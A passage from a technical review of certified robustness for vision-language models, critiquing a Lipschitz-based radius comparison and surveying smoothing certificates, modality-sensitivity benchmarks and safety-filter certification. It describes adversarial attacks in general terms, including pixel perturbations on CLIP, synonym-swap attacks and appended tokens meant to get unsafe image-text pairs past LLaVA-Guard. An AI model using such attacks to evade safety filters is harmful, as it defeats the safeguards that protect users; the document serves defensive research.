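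Wang and colleagues describe this as a perturbation of the text's embedding, but the embeddings only determine the order of the synonyms. Swapping a word for its closest synonym counts as 1 whether their vectors are almost the same or far apart.

### What a constant of at least 1 implies

Wang and colleagues use the Lipschitz inequality to relate changes in the embedding to changes in the pixels. They argue that, since L is at least 1, the embedding generally changes more than the pixels do. A small change to the image would then be enough to move its embedding out of the surrounding safe region, so the image's certified radius would be smaller than that region's radius r.

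The inequality doesn't support this because it only sets an upper limit on how far the embedding moves. If L can be any number that satisfies the inequality, assuming L ≥ 1 doesn't exclude encoders that shrink every change, since an encoder with a bound of 0.5 also has a bound of 1. If L is the smallest such number, the assumption means only that the encoder at least preserves the distance between some pair of inputs, or comes arbitrarily close to doing so.

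Applied correctly, the inequality gives the backward conversion, in which the image radius is at least r/L. This is only a lower bound, and the corollary requires an upper bound of r. The true radius can exceed r even when L is well above 1. In one of the earlier examples with the toy encoder diag(3, 0.5), it was 2r.

This step needs two further conditions. Some image y must produce the nearest embedding at which the answer changes, and the encoder must not shrink the difference between x and y. The distance from x to y is then at most r, so the safe radius for the image can't be larger than r.

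An expansion lower bound of at least 1 would guarantee the second condition for every pair of images, but most encoders have no positive expansion lower bound. The first condition can also fail, because there may be no image that the encoder maps to the nearest failing vector. The attacker then has to reach a failing embedding further away.

Real encoders may well meet both conditions for some images. In the attacks by Schlarmann and colleagues, CLIP's encoder stretched at least one pixel change by a factor of 4.9 or more. That shows expansion in one direction, in CLIP's own units, but not that the direction led to the nearest failing embedding. Showing that would require attacking the whole system, which can be done without a Lipschitz constant.

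The proof also uses the wrong encoder's Lipschitz constant. The corollary assumes a bound on the text encoder, but the step from pixels to embeddings depends on the image encoder, whose constant could be different. The text encoder's constant doesn't help with the text radius either, because the constant relates distances and the radius is a sum of ranks.

### Comparing the two formulas

One can skip the Lipschitz argument and compare the two radii directly. For images, Wang and colleagues use the standard radius for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

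(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The image and text radii are compared in ℓ1. The Gaussian radius for images is normally an ℓ2 radius, but it is also valid in ℓ1 because a change's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length. The table shows both radii for several pairs of probabilities and the values of σω for which the image radius is smaller.

| p_A | p_B | Image radius | Text radius | Image radius is smaller if |
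|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25σ | 0.22/ω | σω < 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.77σ | 0.90/ω | σω < 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.28σ | 1.61/ω | σω < 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.33σ | 3.91/ω | σω < 1.68 |

The corollary puts no such condition on σω, so it is false as stated. The proof relies partly on limits at probabilities outside its assumed range, which can't replace a condition that applies inside it. The proof also includes the claim that the second of the two text formulas always gives the larger value. This is false for the row with 0.6 and 0.1, but the error doesn't affect the radius, which is the larger of the two values anyway.

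The inequality holds for ordinary noise levels. When p_B = 1 − p_A, it holds for every p_A above 0.5 as long as σω is below √(2/π), or about 0.80. Wang and colleagues limit ω to at most 1, so any σ below that threshold is enough. Researchers typically smooth images with σ between 0.25 and 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

But the result then means little, because the two radii have different units. With σ = 0.25, ω = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the image radius is 0.32, which allows a single colour value to change by about 82 of the 255 steps. The text radius is 16, which allows each word of "Please describe the image" to change to any of its four closest synonyms. The image change isn't smaller than the text change just because 0.32 is less than 16. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, the same image radius is 82, which is larger than the text radius.

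Stating the image certificate as an ℓ1 radius also leaves out most of the changes it covers. An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 gives an ℓ1 radius of only 0.32, because the whole change could fall on one value. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, its ℓ1 length can be as large as 124.

Even with common units, the formulas would differ because the noise differs. The staircase distribution approaches a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, as its steps get smaller, although Wang and colleagues describe it as approximately Gaussian when there are enough substitutions. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the ℓ1 radius for Laplace noise of scale b as −b log(2(1 − p)), where p is the top label's probability. With b = 1/ω and p_B = 1 − p_A, this is the second text formula, so that formula would also give the radius for an image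 smoothed with Laplace noise.

According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Laplace noise has the same variance as Gaussian noise when its scale is σ/√2. At that scale, σω is √2, or about 1.41, which is above the limits for both 0.6/0.4 and 0.9/0.1. For a top probability of 0.9, the Gaussian radius is 1.28σ and the Laplace radius is 1.14σ, the reverse of the corollary's order. Above a top probability of about 0.95, the Laplace radius is larger. The order of the two formulas reverses even though the image and the kind of change stay the same, so it can't show which modality is safer.

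Zhang and colleagues provide a fairer alternative. To certify texts against inserted words, they add Gaussian noise directly to the word embeddings, and they note that the method also covers synonym swaps. The radius then has the same formula as for images, so the two radii are equal when σ and the probabilities are equal. Any real difference has to come from how stable the model's answers are under noise in each modality, which has to be measured.

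Wang and colleagues conclude from the smaller radius that the output is more sensitive to the image than to the text. That conclusion would be doubtful even if the corollary were correct. Both radii apply to smoothed models, but people use these systems without smoothing. Models with similar certified radii can also differ widely under attack, as the smoothed CLIP and EVA-CLIP encoders did.

### Experiments on both modalities

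The experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't depend on the proof, so it is separate evidence. But they don't give the noise level or the number of words they replaced, and the result could depend on both. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is barely visible, while noise of 0.5 ruins most pictures. A synonym is supposed to leave the request unchanged, so it should hardly affect a good model. The result shows that one amount of noise had more effect than one amount of rewording.

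Both changes were also untargeted, unlike an attacker's. Random noise is a poor guide to the worst pixel change, and untargeted synonym swaps may likewise be a poor guide to the worst rewording. Zhang and colleagues tested TextFooler, an attack that replaces the words that matter most to a classifier. They had ChatGPT judge the successful attacks, and it rated 58% to 85% of them as keeping the original meaning, depending on the dataset. Text classifiers can therefore fail on rewordings that seem harmless, although many of the successful synonym swaps had apparently changed the meaning.

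Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether models are more sensitive to changes in images or in text. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022) applied 17 kinds of image change and 16 kinds of text change to 12 models and found them more sensitive to the image changes. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task and found them less robust to text changes than to image changes on all three tasks it compared. In both, the most damaging changes were zoom blur for images and character-level errors for text, so the conflict probably comes from differences in the models, the tasks and the strength of each change.

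According to the 2023 benchmark, damaging the text did more harm than damaging the image because many questions could evidently be answered from the text alone. On tasks other than image captioning, the adapted models kept more than half of their performance when the image contained no useful information.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found the reverse in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Changing the instruction lowered performance by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop, while changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position did the most damage. The paper's explanation, supported by further tests, is that the models rely less on the instruction than one would expect and may guess the task from the scene. Low sensitivity to one input can therefore be a fault, since a model that ignores its instructions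 will look very robust to changes in their wording.

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) is the most systematic and most recent comparison. It asked four models to draw boxes around named objects, and used a genetic algorithm to search for small changes to the image, the prompt or both that would make the boxes wrong. The image changes included blur, noise, fog and compression. The text changes included misspellings, synonyms, similar-sounding words and irrelevant additions. Each search had the same limit on the total strength of its changes.

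The table shows the share of single-object images for which the search succeeded, including only images that the model handled correctly before the changes. Badly placed boxes, empty answers and answers in the wrong format all count as successes.

| Model | Images | Image changes only | Text changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 95 | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96 | 20.8% | 100% |
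| InternVL3.5 | 32 | 78.1% | 90.6% |
| Kimi-VL | 52 | 84.6% | 92.3% |

Across all four types of scene in the study, changing only the image was never significantly more effective than changing the text or both. Changing the text was significantly more effective for Qwen and Nemotron, while the differences for Kimi and InternVL weren't significant. Most of Kimi's failures were badly formatted answers, which are weak evidence of whether it could still find the object.

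This counts against a general rule that images are the weaker point, but it doesn't establish the opposite rule. Weissl and colleagues warn that the image and text budgets aren't equivalent, since a strength of 0.3 for fog can't be compared with a strength of 0.3 for misspellings. Some of the text changes also damaged the request. One of the paper's examples turns "elephant" into "ella font", which makes the task harder than adding slight fog to a picture of an elephant would. When people tried the altered tasks, they rejected 21.6% of the cases made for Qwen because the prompt was unclear and 11.5% because the image was unclear.

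The image search also covered only ordinary kinds of damage. It couldn't adjust each pixel separately along the gradient, as the attacks on CLIP did. Qwen resisted fog and blur, but it could still be very fragile to faint patterns designed to attack it. Wang and colleagues may be right about such patterns, although their sensitivity experiment tested random noise instead.

### A matched experiment

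To settle the empirical question, researchers would need to use the same questions for both modalities and make the image and text changes comparable in size. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) meets the first requirement. It takes image–question pairs from standard benchmarks and makes two sets of variants of each pair. In one set the image changes, and in the other the question is reworded or translated without changing its meaning. Every model answers all the variants, so differences between easy and hard questions can't distort the comparison. Researchers who use this design to compare the modalities should also leave out questions that the model can answer without looking at the image.

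The size of the changes is harder to match because pixels and words have no common unit. Researchers could match it using people's judgements. They could show people images and questions altered by varying amounts, and record how often people notice a change and how often they would answer differently. They could then compare the models' failure rates on image and text changes that people notice equally often and that don't alter people's own answers. Weissl and colleagues asked people about their test cases only after the search had finished, whereas this method would use people's judgements to set the perturbation budget.

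Both searches should also be equally thorough. The image search should be able to follow gradients and the text search to try many combinations of synonyms, with the same number of model runs for each. Random changes should be compared separately, since a modality could be fairly robust to them but very fragile to adversarially chosen ones. Researchers should also test a range of perturbation strengths, because which modality is more robust may change as the strength increases.

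Certified radii for images and text are most naturally compared at the input of the language model, where both consist of vectors of the same width. Adding the same Gaussian noise to either set of vectors would give two ℓ2 radii with the same formula and units. However, LLaVA has 576 visual tokens, so if the prompt has 20, equal noise on every entry has an ℓ2 norm about 5.4 times as large for the image as for the text. The vectors' typical norms may differ too, so it would be sensible to report the radii relative to those norms as well. The radii would describe only the language model, and converting the image radius to pixels would require a bound on the image encoder.

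If images failed before text in several models and under each way of matching the changes, Wang and colleagues' empirical claim would be well supported even without the corollary. The existing evidence makes a mixed result more likely. Images would probably fail first when the attacker can design an invisible pattern, while text would probably fail first in some models when the changes are ordinary errors such as blur and misspelling.

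## Whether a guarantee on the encoder protects the whole system

A bound on the encoder protects the answer only if the rest of the system tolerates both changes in the embedding and any changes an attacker makes to the text.

### The joint condition

If LLaVA's encoder and connector have Lipschitz constants of 1.5 and 2, the visual tokens move by at most L_image = 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the change in the image. The language model combines the visual tokens with the word vectors. A change to the word vectors reaches the language model directly, so L_text = 1.

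Suppose this fused stage gives the same answer as long as the movement of the visual tokens plus the movement of the word vectors stays below r. An image change of size ε_image and a text change of size ε_text cause movements of at most L_image ε_image and L_text ε_text, so the answer is safe while

L_image ε_image + L_text ε_text < r.

Let r be 0.6. An image change of 0.2 alone reaches the limit, because 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A text change of 0.6 alone also reaches it, as do an image change of 0.1 and a text change of 0.3 together. Any smaller changes in the same proportions are safe. Certifying the two inputs separately would give radii of 0.2 and 0.6, each correct while the other input stays fixed. But an attacker who used almost all of both radii could cause a movement of almost 1.2, twice what the fused stage tolerates.

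CLIP's score satisfies a condition of this form. If the image embedding moves from z to z′ and the text embedding from t to t′, the score changes by

z′·t′ − z·t = (z′ − z)·t′ + z·(t′ − t).

All four vectors have length 1, so the score changes by at most ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖t′ − t‖. If a search engine accepts captions with a cosine above 0.25 and a pair scores 0.30, then r is 0.05. For LLaVA, there is no comparably simple way to find r.

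### Fusion and the preferred modality

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a joint bound for classifiers that concatenate two embeddings and apply a linear layer. For each modality, the margin ζ is the distance from the embedding to the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one, using only that modality's weights. The factor c, which is the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, converts this distance into a difference in scores. If τ is the margin's Lipschitz constant, an input change of size ε in that modality lowers the score difference by at most cτε. The two inputs together can then change by a total ℓ2 length of at least

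(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

before the wrong class catches up, where β is the difference between the classes' constant terms. If only one input changes, the denominator is that modality's cτ, which Yang and colleagues call its vulnerability indicator.

With a numerator of 0.6 and indicators of 3 and 1, the bound is 0.2 for the first input alone, 0.6 for the second alone, and 0.19 for both together. An attacker therefore gains little by changing the less sensitive input as well. Lowering the larger indicator from 3 to 1 would raise the joint bound to 0.42, while lowering the smaller one to zero would raise it only to 0.2.

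Training often makes this imbalance worse. According to Yang and colleagues, a model tends to rely on whichever modality is easier to learn from, which increases that modality's c and leaves the other with a small margin. If the preferred modality also has a large τ, attacking it alone is enough to change the prediction. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, an ordinary model classified 64.3% of clips correctly. An attack of ℓ2 size 1 lowered this to 61.6% when applied to the images and to 11.0% when applied to the audio, which is worse than the 23.0% the model scored with no audio at all. Image and audio perturbations are measured in different units, though, so these results don't show that the audio encoder is inherently more fragile.

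The remedy has two steps. The first trains the model to enlarge the smaller margin, and the second adjusts the weight of each modality to raise the certified bound. Accuracy rose to 75.8% on clean clips and 32.7% under the audio attack. With adversarial training added, accuracy under that attack was 46.4%, compared with 36.9% for adversarial training alone. The accuracies under attack are empirical, not certified.

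The formula also applies only if the modalities stay separate until the last layer, whereas attention in LLaVA mixes them much earlier. Yang and colleagues tried the margin step on a transformer that mixes audio and video, although the theory doesn't cover such models. Accuracy under the stronger of two audio attacks rose only from 22.8% to 23.7%.

*Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* (Altinses and Schwung, 2025) compares ways of fusing embeddings in networks that compress several inputs and then reconstruct them. For two encoders with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, it gives a constant of √(L₁² + L₂²) for concatenating their outputs and L₁ + L₂ for adding them. With L₁ = 3 and L₂ = 1, these are 3.16 and 4. They apply when both inputs change by the same amount, so changing each by 0.1 moves the concatenated vector by at most 0.32 and the sum by at most 0.4. Measuring the input change by its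 total ℓ2 length instead gives constants of 3 and 3.16.

The lower constant doesn't necessarily make concatenation safer, because a later layer can still add the two halves, and the certified radius depends on how much movement that layer tolerates.

Altinses and Schwung also analyse a simple form of attention that multiplies each embedding by a score for how well it matches the others. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 4M²R², where M is the largest spectral norm of the weight matrices and R is the greatest length of an embedding. With M = 1, the bound is 4 for embeddings of length 1 and 400 for embeddings of length 10, so unscaled embeddings can make the bound very loose. Because the formula is only an upper bound, it doesn't support their conclusion that for R ≤ 1 this attention is more sensitive than concatenation or addition once M² exceeds about 0.35. It does show that small weights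 and short embeddings keep the sensitivity low. Altinses and Schwung use a penalty on the weights to stabilise training.

### Why generated text is harder to certify

For a generated answer, r is how far the embedding can move before the language model's answer changes. Lipschitz bounds on accurate transformers, such as those from Newhouse and colleagues, are far too loose to provide this value.

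Generation can also amplify a small change, because a language model produces one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If an attack changes the first word of a refusal to "Sure", the model continues from "Sure". If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, guaranteeing an exact answer of 100 tokens requires all 100 choices to stay the same under attack, so the radius is the smallest of 100 radii. If one choice has a margin of 0.01 and the others have margins of at least 2, that one choice can make the radius 200 times smaller, even if it is between "big" and "large" and barely affects the meaning.

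Most uses don't require a guarantee on the exact wording, and treating every wording as a separate answer can prevent randomized smoothing from certifying anything. Suppose 40% of the noisy copies of a photograph produce "a cat on a sofa", 35% produce "a cat sitting on a couch" and 25% produce descriptions of a dog. No wording has a majority, so the standard certificate gives no radius. If the two cat descriptions count as one answer, that answer has 75% of the votes and, ignoring sampling error, a certified radius of 0.67σ.

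### Turning answers into classes

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) group answers in this way. They add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, keep the prompt fixed, generate an answer for each copy and pass the answers to an "oracle", usually another language model. The oracle can label answers as harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's list of commands, or check whether two answers mean the same thing. The most common class becomes the output, and the usual formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives the radius.

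The oracle can make mistakes. If it assigns the wrong one of two classes with probability e, and a share q of its labels favour the winning class, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944. When q is above 0.5, p is at least q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can use q in place of p for any error rate below 0.5.

That conclusion requires the oracle to make both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose it labels 30% of harmful answers as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, it labels 58% as harmless. The certificate would still correctly guarantee that the oracle's majority verdict won't change, even though that verdict is wrong. Grouping answers by meaning creates another problem, because the smoothing theorem assumes fixed classes, but the groups depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

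Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 on prompts that ask for harmful content, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the oracle. At their confidence level of 99.9%, the radius can't exceed 0.75 with 100 samples, 1.23 with 1,000 or 1.60 with 10,000, even if every answer is harmless. The average radius with 100 samples was about 60% of the average with 1,000 and about half of the average with 10,000. The maximum radii have almost the same ratios, so the number of samples was probably the main limit for most certified prompts. At least one prompt got no radius because most of the answers were harmful.

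Using fewer noisy copies makes certification much faster. On four A100 processors, up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single answer, because they ran in parallel. Running 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. With 80 to 100 copies, certified accuracy was about 10% lower than with 1,000.

The certificate covers the encoder, connector and language model together, so it needs no Lipschitz constant for any of them. But it applies only to the majority verdict over noisy images, not to LLaVA's single answer to the original image. It also assumes that the attacker does not change the prompt. Even the maximum radius of 1.60 allows every value in a 336 × 336 colour image to change by only 0.7 of one intensity level.

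### Limiting the number of changed elements

An attacker might instead change a few parts of each input by any amount, for example by replacing some video frames and some of the sound. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies against a limited number of such changes. Its method classifies the input many times, each time keeping only a random selection of elements from each modality, and returns the most common class.

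The guarantee comes from selections that miss every changed element, because these are equally likely before and after the attack. If a share s of selections miss the changes, the attack can lower the winner's vote share by at most 1 − s and raise the runner-up's by at most 1 − s. The winner is therefore safe if it leads by at least 2(1 − s), apart from a tiny rounding correction.

In the emotion-recognition test, each input had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each random selection kept 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker replaces eight video frames and eight audio frames, 61% of selections contain none of the replaced frames, so the winning label needs a lead of 0.78. The method certified a correct answer for more than 40% of the test inputs. An earlier method, which draws one random selection from both modalities combined, certified none.

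With ten replaced frames of each kind, certified accuracy was zero, partly because the test used only 100 selections. The winner would need a lead of 0.93, but 100 unanimous votes can establish a lead of at most about 0.87 at the chosen confidence level. More selections would help only up to 11 replaced frames of each kind, because when 12 are replaced, fewer than half of the selections miss every change.

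Wang, Fu and colleagues also found that it helps to keep fewer elements from the modality the attacker can change more, provided accuracy on clean inputs doesn't suffer. This resembles lowering the larger vulnerability indicator. The certificate suits attacks that replace frames or corrupt a few pixels, but not those that add a faint pattern to every pixel. Their tests covered emotion recognition and road detection, not language models.

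### Certifying image and text changes together

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying a model against an attacker who changes both the image and the text. The paper applies it to LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels an image and its text as safe or unsafe. The attacker wants an unsafe pair to be labeled safe, and can change the image by up to ε in ℓ2 norm and append up to d tokens to the text.

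A picture and a sentence can be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, "Look how many people love you" is a kind sentence, but it becomes an insult over a picture of an empty desert. A filter that checked the picture and the sentence separately would correctly label both as safe. Proving those labels stable would not stop the insult, so the guarantee has to cover the label for the pair.

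The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and, with probability β, replaces each token in the region where the attacker can append text with a random one. The image-text pair's score is the probability p that LLaVA-Guard labels a noisy copy as unsafe. To find the lowest score an attack could cause, Delattre and colleagues consider every classifier with the same p on the original pair. The classifier with the lowest score after the attack labels a noisy copy unsafe only if the ratio of its likelihood under the attacked pair to its likelihood under the original is below some cut-off. Since the image noise and text noise are independent, this ratio is the product of the ratio for the image and the ratio for the text.

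With text alone, the ratio takes only a few values, so there may be no cut-off that gives exactly p. Gaussian noise on the image makes the ratio continuous, so exactly one cut-off gives p, and a one-dimensional search can find it.

A simplified version shows how the two kinds of change share one tolerance. With probability β^d, the noise replaces all d appended tokens, leaving almost no trace of the attacker's text. In the worst case, all the "safe" labels for the original pair fall within this fraction of the noisy copies. At least a share

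s = (p − 1 + β^d) / β^d

of that fraction is then unsafe, and the image change lowers Φ⁻¹(s) by at most ε/σ, as in ordinary smoothing. The attacked pair's score is therefore at least about

β^d Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ).

The filter labels a pair unsafe if its score exceeds a threshold of 0.000046. If β = 0.25 (the value in the main tests), σ = 1 and LLaVA-Guard labels all 10,000 noisy copies as unsafe, the largest certified image change is about 7.2 with no appended tokens, 6.5 with one, 4.6 with three and 1.7 with five. There is no guarantee with six. As in the joint Lipschitz condition, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses the full image radius and the full text radius at once.

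The table gives averages for 100 pairs from Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned pictures. Delattre and colleagues chose only pairs for which at least one method certified something, so the averages are higher than they would be for all pairs.

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

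Covering both kinds of change therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly on average when the attacker appends one token. For an image change of 0.5 together with three appended tokens, the method certified 38% of pairs with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. In a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 examples, only 7.5% combined an image and text that were harmless separately but unsafe together. Those examples averaged 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

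The guarantee is much weaker when the attacker can change words anywhere in the prompt, averaging 1.02 tokens for text smoothing and 0.33 for the hybrid method. The noise then has to cover the whole prompt, and it often destroys the meaning that made the pair unsafe. At β = 0.25, the smoothed filter caught 91% to 95% of unsafe pairs when the noise covered only appended text, but about a third when it covered the whole prompt.

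### What the low threshold does

The image radii depend heavily on the threshold of 0.000046, which labels a pair unsafe if more than about 1 noisy copy in 22,000 is unsafe. Lowering the threshold makes it easier to certify that an unsafe pair will stay flagged, although Delattre and colleagues call this value conservative. Using a majority vote instead would shrink each image radius by 3.9σ, or to zero if the radius is smaller than that. The average radius of 3.99 must come from tests with σ above 0.5, because no radius could exceed 3.6 at σ = 0.5. If σ was 1, as in their other tests, the reduction would be nearly as large as the average radius.

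Their attacks on 20 examples support the same conclusion. With image and text changes at the certified limits, about 74% of the noisy copies were labeled "safe", so a majority vote would have let many of these pairs through. (The paper at one point describes this figure as the share of trials that crossed the threshold, but that would contradict the certificate.) With four more appended tokens than certified, the figure was 90%. The certificate held in these tests only because the filter reacts to even very rare "unsafe" labels.

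A filter this sensitive may flag many harmless pairs, but the main tests use only unsafe pairs, so they don't measure false alarms. The filter also has to estimate the score from samples. If an attack lowers the score to just above the threshold, 10,000 noisy copies have only a 37% chance of including even one "unsafe" label. Raising that chance to 99% takes 100,000 copies. The 10,000-copy certificate took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

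Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert's random selection on about 100 of these pairs. Keeping half of the text and half of the image lowered the average share of "unsafe" labels from 100% to 12%, because the insult often depends on a few words and one part of the picture. They report that no pair stayed above the threshold, but this threshold can't be 0.000046, since an average of 12% is far above that. MMCert would still probably certify few of these pairs, because when it keeps half of the elements, changing a single one can lower the score by up to 0.5, and the average score is only 0.12. The possible drop also exceeds the average score at the other proportions they tested. MMCert works better when the evidence is spread over many frames or pixels.

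### One certificate for many uses, or one for each decision

Certifying an encoder once saves computation because many tasks can reuse the result. Suppose a user asks 20 questions about one image. Certifying each answer with 10,000 noisy copies of the image takes 200,000 runs of the whole system. Smoothing only the encoder, as in Feature-Space Smoothing, takes 10,000 runs of the encoder and 20 of the language model.

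The encoder's guarantee protects the answers only if r is known for each question. For the cosine-score certificate, a short formula gives r, so an encoder bound is enough to certify matching an image with fixed texts. For generated answers, one could estimate r by adding noise to the visual tokens and word vectors and sorting the resulting answers into classes, but this would again take thousands of runs of the language model for every question and lose most of the computation saved.

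Certifying through the encoder also tends to give smaller radii because, like the angle bound in Feature-Space Smoothing, it has to allow for embedding movement in every direction. A certificate for the final decision counts only changes that affect that decision. It can also cover changes to the text, which never pass through the image encoder, but it has to be repeated for every new image, prompt and set of answer classes, which is its main weakness.

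For now, encoder certificates make more sense for search and for classification against fixed texts, while certifying each decision is the only practical option for generated answers. An efficient way to calculate a tight bound on how much embedding change a language model can tolerate would make encoder certificates practical for generated answers too.

A direct comparison would show which method is better for a given use. Researchers could take a vision-language model whose image encoder has a known bound, ask several questions with fixed answer classes about each image, and certify every answer both ways. They should test both methods on the same image and text changes, with the same total computing time. They should then compare the share of correct answers certified at each radius, the accuracy on clean inputs and, for safety filters, the rate of false alarms. Varying the number of questions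 per image would show when sharing the encoder's certificate becomes worthwhile. The test should also include image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination, since a stable image embedding gives the least assurance for those.
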